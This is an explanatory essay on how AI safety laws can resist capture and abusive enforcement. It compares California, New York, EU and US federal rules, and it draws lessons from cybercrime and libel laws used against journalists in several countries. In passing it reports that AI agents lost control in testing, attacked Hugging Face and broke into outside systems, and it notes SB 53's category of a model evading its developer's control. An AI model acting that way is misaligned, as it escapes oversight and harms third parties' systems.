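# Designing AI safety regulation that resists capture and abusive enforcement

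## What AI safety rules require, and two ways they can be misused

AI safety regulation governs how companies build, test and release the most capable artificial intelligence models. It aims to prevent very large harms, such as AI-run cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws since 2024. These laws give officials power over companies whose products people use every day to write, look things up and do research.

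After the AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" in early 2026. The label would in effect have barred federal agencies and contractors from dealing with the company. A court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction. EFF, a US digital-rights group, argued in a brief that the government had no legitimate security concern and wanted to punish an uncooperative company.

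The Pentagon did this using a power over government suppliers, not a safety rule. But a law that lets an official fine a company, demand its records or stop a product launch raises the same worry, because the official can threaten the company with those powers.

Abusive enforcement is the use of a valid legal power for a purpose the law does not allow, such as punishing criticism or harming a rival. The official usually gives a pretext, a stated legal reason that is not the real one. Pretext is hard to prove because the stated reason can be true. For example, a company may have filed a report late, but the official may be suing over a speech its chief executive gave. Much of the proof comes from comparing how the same official treated other companies that filed late.

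Regulatory capture is the opposite failure, in which the regulated industry steers a regulator, or the rules themselves, toward private benefit and away from the public purpose. Lobbying alone is not capture, since a company can persuade a legislature to drop a clause that was bad.

The usual safeguards against capture make abusive enforcement easier, and vice versa. A legislature that fears capture will want a regulator with its own technical staff, wide discretion, heavy fines and the ability to act before a company's lawyers can delay it. An official who wanted to punish a critic would ask for much the same. A legislature that fears abuse will instead narrow the duties, cap the fines and require the agency to go to court for every action, which lets a rich company that understands its own models better than anyone in government outlast the agency.

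### The four legal tools

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, a legal category of very large harm. The plan must cover how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must follow its plan, and the state can penalize it if it doesn't.

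The company writes the plan that the state will hold it to. This costs the state little and lets the standard keep up with the technology, but it also gives the company a reason to be vague, because a vague plan is hard to breach. A company that writes a detailed and demanding plan gives the attorney general more grounds to sue.

Incident reports are notices to a public body that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, a listed kind of harm. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts them from both developers and the public.

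An order restricting a model or a company is quicker and blunter. An official can bar a model from sale or bar a company from serving certain customers, and the losses can start before any court has reviewed the reasons. SB 53 contains no such power, but Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. US federal officials have so far relied on powers from other fields of law, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a dedicated power to block unsafe models, put a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

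Liability mostly applies after harm has happened, but LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from a legal research institute, points out that it also helps prevent harm, because the prospect of paying damages changes what companies do beforehand. In the primer's comparison, preventive rules suit harms that nobody can undo, but lawmakers have to predict those harms and may write the rules too broadly. Rules that respond to harm can be based on what actually happened, but the first victims bear the loss and then have to seek compensation. The difference also matters for abusive enforcement, because an official who acts before any harm has happened is relying on a forecast, and a court has less to check it against.

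AI companies can be held liable under laws that were not written for AI. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's AI agents launched in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's first page cites the state's general statutes on unfair competition and nuisance, but not SB 53, its frontier AI law.

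### The rules in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model and to report serious incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must have a safety plan. The penalty clause also applies only to these large developers.

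Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act also has two tiers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that incident reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the Act.

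The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The cuts could reflect capture, or they could be a safeguard against abusive enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's stated objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and an abusive enforcer would want broad, unspecific duties backed by eight-figure fines. The amendments alone do not settle which explanation is right.

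The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reaches further than either state law. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the companies that provide those models since August 2, 2026. Each company must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though the Act relaxes some of these requirements for open-source models. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

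| Rule | Who is covered | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Text or account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in effect since January 1, 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney General only | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act (in effect from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney General for penalties; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Morrison Foerster |
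| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Articles 51 to 55, 88 and 101 of the Act |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2, 2026) | Developers who volunteer models with advanced cyber capabilities | Nobody; the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count | None | Section 3 of the order |

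Illinois followed in July 2026 with a third state law. It mirrors the California and New York acts and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It also requires a yearly independent audit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). LawAI thinks the California and New York laws are already becoming a national standard in practice. The White House has opposed state AI laws since its December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

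### The federal order of June 2, 2026

The US federal arrangement is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. The order rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

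Industry helped shape the executive order. President Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This is weak evidence of capture, because the final 30-day window was still longer than some in the industry had wanted, and nobody has shown that 90 days would have made the public safer.

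The secrecy around the order is more serious. Officials finished the testing framework by their August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The threshold for coverage is also secret, and the tests exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike, which is the main way to expose a pretext.

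The scheme may not be fully voluntary in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. Gao adds that in late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved some customers individually.

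At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed another White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball took this as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### No new rules, narrower rules or better-guarded ones

Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued against regulating AI models in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay about SB 1047 published in Hyperdimensional before the bill was vetoed. Ball assumes that AI will threaten the income of well-connected professions over ten or twenty years, and that regulators bend to pressure from such groups. In his hypothetical, California sets up an agency to police catastrophic risk, and no catastrophe arrives. Meanwhile, AI tutoring draws children out of public schools, which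 alarms the teachers' unions. The agency has no authority over schooling, but it regulates the models that the tutors run on, and it holds many safety certifications written to a standard that experts disagree about. It finds fault with one of them, sends a stern letter and then a subpoena, and perhaps files a lawsuit. At the next session, grateful legislators give the agency more staff and wider powers.

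Ball describes abusive enforcement on a pretext, which neither the AI industry nor a vengeful official triggers. Ball argues from incentives and cites no agency's actual record, so the argument depends on its two assumptions, which are fairly easy to accept. It also fits some laws better than others. SB 1047 would have let its new agency change at will the computing threshold for models that developers adapt from existing ones. SB 53 created no such agency. The statute sets its thresholds, and California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's amended RAISE Act moves back toward what Ball feared by giving the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

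One reader commented on the essay that rejecting a modest law now may lead to a worse one later. The reader argued that after a scandal, politicians with no existing agency to point to will panic and pass a broader law that is subject to the same bad incentives.

Ball would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. But general laws on conduct also give officials wide discretion, as the breadth of the statutes in California's suit against OpenAI suggests. And the Pentagon acted against Anthropic without any federal AI safety statute, so forgoing new safety rules would not have reduced its power to do so. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that limiting it is as urgent as limiting the companies.

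EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation, so long as the rules are rational, evenhanded and no heavier than necessary. It objects to the export controls on Anthropic partly because other models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary scheme, and partly because it regards software as speech, a principle it helped establish in 1990s litigation over encryption. EFF also played down the danger, but Gao reports that by early August both OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their agents broke into outside systems during tests. This weakens EFF's assessment of the risk, but its complaint about unequal treatment does not depend on the risk being small.

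Some supporters of safety law see the misuse of executive power as a reason to legislate. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before an August meeting with AI companies, questioning the basis for the export controls on Anthropic and asking for public rules made with Congress instead of shifting orders. Anthropic, according to Gao, wants mandatory testing and would let the government block high-risk models. This position makes sense even for a company that had just been subject to such an order, because a statute can set the grounds for a block and the route of appeal in advance. OpenAI prefers a single federal standard that replaces state laws, and Google prefers an industry-backed audit body under federal oversight. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favor open-weight models, oppose early restrictions on the models themselves.

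Ball and the senators disagree mainly about whether written limits last. The senators are asking Congress to bind officials with clearly written laws. In Ball's story, the law is clear enough at the start, but the legislature later loosens it to reward an agency that has made itself useful.

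## How cybercrime, false-news and criminal defamation laws were used against journalists

Ball's safety agency is hypothetical, but governments have passed other laws to deal with dangers online, and the use of those laws is documented. Since the early 2010s, many countries have made it a crime to spread false news or defame someone on the internet, often in the same law that banned hacking and online fraud. Politicians, officials and private complainants then used those laws against reporters. These are criminal laws that apply to everybody, whereas AI safety rules mostly bind companies and carry fines, so the two will not fail in exactly the same way. Still, the thousands of cases so far show fairly well which parts of a law cause harm.

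### From complaint to jail

Bangladesh's Digital Security Act, in force from October 2018 to September 2023, is among the best-documented examples. The government presented it as protection for citizens online, and parts of it dealt with hacking, fraud and identity theft, but it also criminalized speech. Khanna and Epps (2025) list six speech offenses in their study of the Act for the Clooney Foundation for Justice and the Centre for Governance Studies (CGS), a Bangladeshi think tank. Publishing "offensive, false or threatening" information to annoy or insult a person carried up to three years in prison, and posts that worsened law and order carried up to seven.

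It took very little to start a case, and the complainant did not have to be the person insulted. A vulgar remark about Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina appeared on Facebook, apparently from the journalist Lutfur Rahman Shawon, though it is unclear whether Shawon wrote it. A leader of the ruling party's student wing complained to the police that the post had harmed the student leader's own reputation as a good citizen.

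*The Ordeal* (Riaz, 2024) explains that police officers could search, seize and arrest on suspicion alone, without a warrant. Fourteen of the Act's 20 offenses were non-bailable, so the accused had no right to release before trial. In May 2020 police opened a case against Ikhtiyar Uddin Azad, a journalist who had written on Facebook about food shortages during the pandemic. Azad spent eight months in detention and was acquitted nearly three years later.

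Accurate reporting gave journalists little protection. In 2021 three journalists in the northern district of Thakurgaon reported that a hospital was giving COVID-19 patients about 70 taka worth of food a day, when the budget allowed 300. The hospital's superintendent complained to the police. Eleven months later the police filed a charge sheet in which they conceded that the food supply had run short for a day or two.

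Most of the cases that Khanna and Epps examined never reached trial. Courts convicted two of the 396 journalists in their data, and the High Court later put one of those two cases on hold. Khanna and Epps conclude that the legal process was itself the punishment. Police arrested the writer Mushtaq Ahmed over posts about the government's handling of the pandemic, and he died in prison in February 2021 while awaiting trial.

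### A spelling correction in the Philippines

The best-known prosecution of this kind ended in a conviction, and the complainant had a real grievance. On May 29, 2012, the Philippine news site Rappler published a story about cars that the country's chief justice had borrowed from a businessman, Wilfredo Keng. The story cited an intelligence report that linked Keng to human trafficking, drug smuggling and a murder. A few months later the Philippines passed its Cybercrime Prevention Act, which made libel through a computer a separate crime. Rappler updated the page on February 19, 2014, and said it was changing "evation" to "evasion" (Philstar, 2020).

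In June 2020 a Manila court convicted Maria Ressa, Rappler's chief executive, and Reynaldo Santos, the researcher who wrote the story. The court applied the cybercrime law to an article older than the law by treating the 2014 update as a new publication, according to the verdict reprinted in PNL Law's *Decision in People vs. Reynaldo Santos, Jr., Maria Angelita Ressa and Rappler* (2020). It relied on an older rule in Philippine libel law that each publication of a defamatory statement is a separate offense, whether or not the text has changed. It dismissed a Rappler editor's testimony about the typo as hearsay.

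The case also depended on a long time limit, because prosecutors brought the charges only in 2019. Ordinary libel in the Philippines has a one-year limit. The cybercrime law set no limit, so the court applied a general statute on time limits and arrived at 12 years, according to GMA News' *Affirming DOJ, court calls Rappler article ‘republication,’ says prescriptive period 12 years*.

The court presumed malice because Keng was a private person, so the defense had to show a justifiable reason for publishing. The court also found actual malice, saying that Rappler had not checked the claims and had ignored a certificate from the drug enforcement agency clearing Keng. But Keng's lawyer obtained that certificate in August 2016, so it is not evidence of what Ressa and Santos knew in February 2014, the date of the alleged crime.

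Keng's side is stronger than most accounts of the case allow. His lawyer spent about seven months asking Rappler for a correction or a chance to reply. A Rappler reporter interviewed the lawyer and drafted an article, but it never ran. The editor testified that more urgent news had displaced it. A man publicly accused of murder and trafficking should have some remedy. But it is strange to convict the site's chief executive of a crime over a corrected spelling mistake, and the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, a Philippine group, said the court had misapplied the old cases on republication.

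The Court of Appeals upheld the convictions in 2022 and added eight months and 20 days to the maximum sentence, CBS News reported. But in March 2026 the Solicitor General, who represents the state in appeals, asked the Supreme Court to acquit both defendants, according to GMA News' *OSG pushes for acquittal of Maria Ressa, Reynaldo Santos* (2026). In a separate case, *Causing v. People*, the Supreme Court had cut the time limit for filing cyber libel charges to one year. Keng had found the article by 2016, so the 2019 charges came too late. Ressa's appeal was still pending in April 2026, seven years after her first arrest.

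The verdict alone is not enough to establish whether this was abusive enforcement, because a court can stretch a law in good faith. The wider pattern is better evidence. Ressa and Rappler faced 23 legal cases from 2019 on, including charges of tax evasion, and by 2026 only the libel case remained, according to PEN International (2026). Rappler had been reporting on killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's drug war before regulators ordered it to shut down. The Supreme Court also ruled for Rappler on that order, after more than eight years, according to Bulatlat's *SC decision on Rappler case another victory for press freedom* (2026).

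### False news in Pakistan and Jordan

Unlike libel, offenses of spreading false news often do not require a victim. An amendment to Pakistan's 2016 Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), enacted on January 29, 2025, added section 26A, which sets a prison term of up to three years for deliberately spreading false information online that could cause fear, panic or unrest. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that the amendment never defines "fake or false". Another provision bans content when "sufficient reasons exist to believe it may be fake or false", according to *Pakistan*, an article on the refugee-information site ecoi.net. Under that wording, an official could act against a story without showing that anything in it was untrue.

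Arrests began within months. Police took Waheed Murad, a reporter for *Urdu News*, from his home at night for alleged online disinformation, and a court later granted him bail, DW reported. Prosecutors accused another man of spreading false information about an attack on a train in Balochistan, according to Global Voices' *Criminalized and silenced* (2025). The editor of the fact-checking department at the broadcaster Geo News is among those challenging section 26A in court. The petition argues that the section's vague wording discourages investigative reporting, The Standard (2026) reports. Fact-checkers have to repeat false claims to correct them, so they have more reason than most to want its terms defined.

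Jordan replaced its cybercrime law in August 2023. Article 15 punishes false news that targets national security or community peace with at least three months in prison, a fine of 5,000 to 20,000 dinars, or both. Other provisions cover "character assassination" and stirring up strife. Prosecutors can bring some of these cases without a complaint from a victim if the speech concerned a state body. The state media regulator filed a complaint against the journalist Hiba Abu Taha over an article that accused Jordanian companies of helping to move goods to Israel during the war in Gaza. In June 2024 a court sentenced her to a year in prison under the law for the article.

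### A web page's source code in Missouri

Something similar nearly happened in the United States. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a Missouri education department website was exposing teachers' Social Security numbers. The numbers were in the page's source code, the text a website sends to every visitor's browser, which anyone can read with a couple of clicks. The newspaper told the department and held its story until the department took the page down.

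Governor Mike Parson then called it hacking at a press conference and asked the county prosecutor and the state highway patrol to investigate. State emails made public later showed that officials had first drafted a statement thanking the newspaper. The prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022.

Missouri's offense of tampering with computer data was loosely worded, and the complainant had power and a motive. But the police did not arrest Renaud or seize his computer, and the decision to charge him was made by a locally elected prosecutor who did not work for the governor. The case might have gone very differently under the Bangladeshi Act. Even so, Renaud spent four months under threat of prosecution for a report that had made the state's website safer. Turkey has gone further and created an offense of falsely reporting a data leak.

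### Counting the cases

Laws of this kind are common. In *Chilling Legislation*, a 2023 report for the Center for International Media Assistance, Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw found that 78 countries had passed laws against false or misleading information online between 2011 and 2022. A 2022 UNESCO brief on the misuse of the judicial system against free expression reported that at least 160 countries still treat defamation as a crime. Both figures count countries with these laws, regardless of how often they use them.

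The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group, found 361 journalists in jail worldwide in its census for December 1, 2024. Four of them were in Nigeria under the Cybercrimes Act, TheCable reported. The census covers a single day, so it leaves out anyone the police detained and released earlier in the year. That is a serious gap here, because short detentions are one of the main ways officials use these laws.

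The Bangladeshi data also cover who complained. Khanna and Epps took 222 cases from a CGS tracker, then interviewed journalists and collected court papers in 30 of those cases.

| Who complained | Cases, out of 222 |
|---|---|
| Politicians | 73 |
| Government employees | 34 |
| Private employees, educators, lawyers and businesspeople | 30 |
| Other journalists | 28 |

The complainant is unknown in some of the remaining cases. Close to 70 percent of the politicians belonged to the Awami League, then the ruling party. They were the largest single group of complainants, but they filed only about 50 cases, fewer than one in four. Many other complainants used the Act to settle private scores. After a fight at the Rangpur Press Club, the journalist Afroza Sarkar named her alleged attackers in a live video on Facebook. She then faced three complaints under the Act, at least one of them from a man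 she had named. A legislator who worries only about a vindictive government would miss cases like Sarkar's.

Police were most likely to detain a journalist when the complainant was a politician or government employee. Police may have been doing favors for powerful people, or powerful people may have complained about the stories that police considered most serious. The case files fit the first explanation better. In one case, a party official objected to an article about 630 bags of rice found in a warehouse belonging to a local party leader's brother.

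The tracker relies on public sources, mostly news reports, and its information on some cases stops in 2019. It probably misses cases in small towns. It also overstates journalists' share of the accused, because newspapers are more likely to report a journalist's arrest than a shopkeeper's. The government admitted to 7,001 cases against 21,867 people by January 2023, according to The Business Standard's *Politicians, journos prime targets of DSA cases in 5 years*. CGS knew the professions of only about 1,500 of the accused, and close to 30 percent of those were journalists. That share can't be assumed to hold for all 21,867.

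A bigger problem is that these counts don't measure how often the laws worked as intended. In Pakistan, a Senate committee learned in August 2025 that police had registered 689 cases under PECA, nine of them against journalists, ThePrint reported. PECA also covers hacking, online fraud and the sharing of intimate pictures without consent. Some of the other 680 cases must have helped victims, and some were surely attempts to punish ordinary people for criticizing politicians. Without a breakdown by offense and outcome, it is impossible to tell what share of the cases were abusive. The low conviction rate in Bangladesh suggests abuse, but it covers only cases against journalists.

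Counts of prosecutions also leave out cases where the threat of prosecution was enough to suppress a story. In August 2025 Nigerian police twice arrested Azuka Francisca Ogujiuba, a website publisher who had posted a court injunction about a disputed land sale. They released her after she took the article down and wrote an apology, according to CPJ's *3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations, despite reform* (2025). She never faced a trial, so a count of prosecutions would not include her, or any editors who dropped a story after reading about her arrest.

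### Narrowing the offense in Nigeria

Nigeria tried to fix its cyberstalking law by narrowing it. Section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act of 2015 originally covered messages that the sender knew to be false and sent to cause "annoyance", "insult" or "needless anxiety". In 2019 police used it to arrest Agba Jalingo, a publisher who had accused a state governor of corruption. A court later acquitted him, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Since a February 2024 amendment, the section has covered only pornographic messages and statements that the sender knows to be false and makes to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. The amendment kept the maximum sentence of three years in prison.

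On paper, the amendment is a large improvement because a prosecutor has to prove that the writer knew the statement was false and meant to cause serious harm, which should rule out nearly all honest reporting. Yet CPJ counted at least 25 journalists whom the authorities prosecuted under the Act before the amendment and five in the 21 months after it, or about three a year in both periods. The numbers are small, and other things may have changed at the same time, but these counts are not evidence that the amendment reduced prosecutions. Reporters Without Borders, using a wider definition that includes arrests, counted at least eight journalists between February and September 2024, according to *Journalists and media workers*, a report from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

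Narrowing one section of a law does little when police can still arrest someone first and look for an offense afterwards, and when prosecutors can bring a similar charge under another law. On September 18, 2025, police in Abuja detained an investigative journalist known as Fejiro Oliver and flew him to Delta State, whose governor he had accused of mismanagement. The charges were cyberbullying and cyberstalking. A court set bail at 15 million naira, about $10,400, which he could not pay. The next day the authorities filed two more charges, for defamation under the ordinary criminal code.

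The new wording mattered only to people who reached a judge and had enough money and patience to argue. The four journalists in CPJ's 2024 census spent almost six months in jail before an out-of-court settlement freed them.

### A higher standard of proof in the Philippines

Philippine courts have been making cyber libel harder to prove. In January 2026 the Supreme Court acquitted Jade Karla Tan, who had written on Facebook that a mayor took bribes for building permits. Murcia (2026), in *Supreme Court Sets Higher Standard for Cyber Libel Against Public Officials*, explains that when the target is a public official, prosecutors must now prove actual malice, meaning that the writer knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The lower courts had relied on Tan's grudge against the mayor and her failure to check her claims, but the Supreme Court held that neither was enough.

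Nine months later, on a Saturday afternoon, police arrested Philip Lustre Jr., the author of a book on the Duterte government's drug war, as he left a news forum in Quezon City. The complainant was Manases Carpio, the husband of Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter. Lustre said he had not known of any complaint and went home that evening after posting bail of 48,000 pesos, according to Bustamante (2026), in *Cyber libel complaints spark press freedom concerns*. The day before the arrest, Representative Paolo Duterte's complaint against the broadcaster GMA had reached prosecutors. It sought 20 million pesos and named the company's chairman and three news anchors. Neither Carpio nor Paolo Duterte had to prove actual malice for their complaints to get that far. The new standard helps at trial, where Tan needed it, but it does not prevent an arrest before trial.

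The one-year time limit may be the better safeguard. A judge can apply it by comparing two dates, without deciding what anybody knew or intended, and the government now accepts that the limit should end Ressa's case. In 2026 the Supreme Court refused to reconsider the limit, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SC* (2026). However, the year still runs from the day the complainant discovers the post, so an old article can remain a risk for as long as nobody has complained about it.

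### Van Buren and the good-faith research policy

The United States narrowed its main computer crime law in two steps. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to "exceed authorized access". Some courts had read the second phrase to cover anyone who used a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden, which could make it a crime for an employee to check football scores on an office computer.

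Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. In *Van Buren v. United States* (June 2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access only by entering files or databases that are off limits to them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the government's reading would have criminalized "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The Court did not decide whether a written policy can put something off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

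The Supreme Court decided *Van Buren* four months before Governor Parson's press conference, but the ruling interpreted a federal statute, and the governor was relying on a Missouri one.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy protects someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. It does not protect extortion, even if the person calls it research.

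This protects researchers earlier than a court ruling does, because it applies before charges are filed. But the department can withdraw it as easily as it issued it, and researchers cannot enforce it in court. It also does not bind state prosecutors or the companies that can bring civil suits under the same Act. Its effect is hard to measure, since a prosecution that never happens usually leaves no public trace. The definition also has a gap for AI, because someone who tests whether a chatbot shows racial bias or gives dangerous advice may not be looking for a "security flaw".

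### Repeal and re-enactment in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has replaced its cybercrime law three times, and each time the government described the change as a reform. The earliest of these laws, the Information and Communication Technology Act of 2006, saw little use until a 2013 amendment toughened its speech offense and let police arrest people without a warrant. Cases then rose sharply, according to Riaz. The Digital Security Act replaced those provisions in 2018 and split the old offense into several new ones, some with longer sentences. When its turn came in 2023, the law minister said of the abuse, "we have changed its name". The changes to the main speech offenses, as Khanna and Epps set them out, look like this:

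| Offense | 2018 Act | 2023 Act | 2025 ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or false information meant to annoy or insult | Up to 3 years | Up to 2 years | Removed |
| Defamation | Up to 3 years | Fine only | Removed |
| Propaganda against the 1971 liberation war or national symbols | Up to 10 years | Up to 5 years | Removed |
| Worsening law and order | Up to 7 years, no right to bail | Up to 5 years, right to bail | Narrowed to religious or ethnic hate speech; up to 2 years |

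Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2024) describes the 2023 Act as a rehash of almost all the repressive provisions before it. That is fair for the offenses, but the Act also changed the procedure by giving most of the accused a right to bail and requiring a warrant for most arrests, though a separate clause still let police arrest on suspicion. CGS recorded 71 cases in the Act's first 17 months, about four a month. For the 2018 Act, it had identified the complainant in 859 cases over five years, about 14 a month. The fall is partly due to the Hasina government losing power in August 2024 and the interim government telling officials to stop registering cases. The comparison still hints that bail and warrants can matter more than the wording of the offense.

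Repeal also did little for people already accused. The 2023 Act contained a savings clause that let cases under the repealed law continue, including all of the roughly 6,000 still pending, 86 percent of the total. An amendment to the 2025 ordinance later canceled the cases under most of the speech provisions, but by late 2025 the government had not published a complete list of them. In June 2025, a month after the 2023 Act was repealed, police arrested an 18-year-old under it over a Facebook post.

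The 2025 ordinance is the most serious of these reforms. It removes offenses, requires the complaint to come from the person affected, and makes filing a false complaint a crime. Under those rules, the student leader could not have complained on the prime minister's behalf. But the ordinance still punishes hate speech that "creates anxiety". It is also temporary and would lapse if the next Parliament did not adopt it, which could bring back the 2023 Act.

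Meanwhile, the prosecution of journalists moved to other laws. After August 2024, those at risk were journalists whom the new authorities saw as loyal to Hasina, and the charges included instigating murder during that summer's protests. In May 2025, a newspaper counted at least 266 journalists named in cases connected to the protests. Some of the people who had filed such cases said that police or local politicians had told them to sign the papers, and that they had not known whom they were accusing. Better cybercrime laws could not have helped these journalists, because the cases were brought under other laws.

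### What made these laws easy to abuse

The laws in these cases did not all share the same faults, but the following features came up repeatedly:

- The offense depends on a reaction, such as annoyance, anxiety or disorder, which almost any critical story can cause.
- Prosecutors can bring a case without evidence that the writer knew the statement was false.
- People who have suffered no harm themselves can file the complaint, and they risk nothing if it fails.
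- Police can arrest someone or take a phone before a judge has seen the evidence, and bail is unavailable or too expensive.
- The time limit is long, or a trivial event such as a corrected typo can restart it.
- The person who decides whether to prosecute answers to the politician who wants the prosecution.
- Other laws contain similar offenses, so narrowing one of them changes only the charge.
- Old cases survive the repeal of the law.

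## Which words in AI rules could be stretched to cover speech

Words such as "annoyance" and "anxiety" let police in Bangladesh and Nigeria treat ordinary criticism as a crime. AI rules contain vague words too. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, proposed a good test for them in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026). Suppose a company builds a chatbot that tells users the government's tariff policy is misguided. An official who dislikes the answer could call the chatbot deceptive or manipulative and forbid its release. Patel thinks terms like "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a power-hungry leader could make them mean anything.

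That is true of some of these terms, but not of "catastrophic risk" as California defines it.

| Term | Where it appears | What an enforcer must show | Could it reach the tariff answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" | California SB 53 | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | No |
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Impaired free choice and significant harm | Very unlikely |
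| "Systemic risk" | EU AI Act, Article 3 | Large-scale effects specific to the most advanced models | Only by a stretch |
| "Harmful manipulation" | EU Code of Practice | Strategic distortion of beliefs, by means that include persuasion | Possibly |
| "Deceptive", "biased", "threat to national security" | Laws that leave them undefined | Mostly the official's own judgment | Yes |

### Catastrophic risk in California

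SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to three kinds of incident, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. In the first, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user. This definition does not cover a model telling people that tariffs raise prices.

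SB 53's list of covered conduct protects speech better than its numerical thresholds do. The law defines property as "tangible or intangible", so a lawyer might stretch it to include a billion-dollar fall in share prices after a chatbot frightened investors. The claim would still fail, because giving a pessimistic opinion is not on the list. The statute also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and most criticism of tariffs falls under that exclusion.

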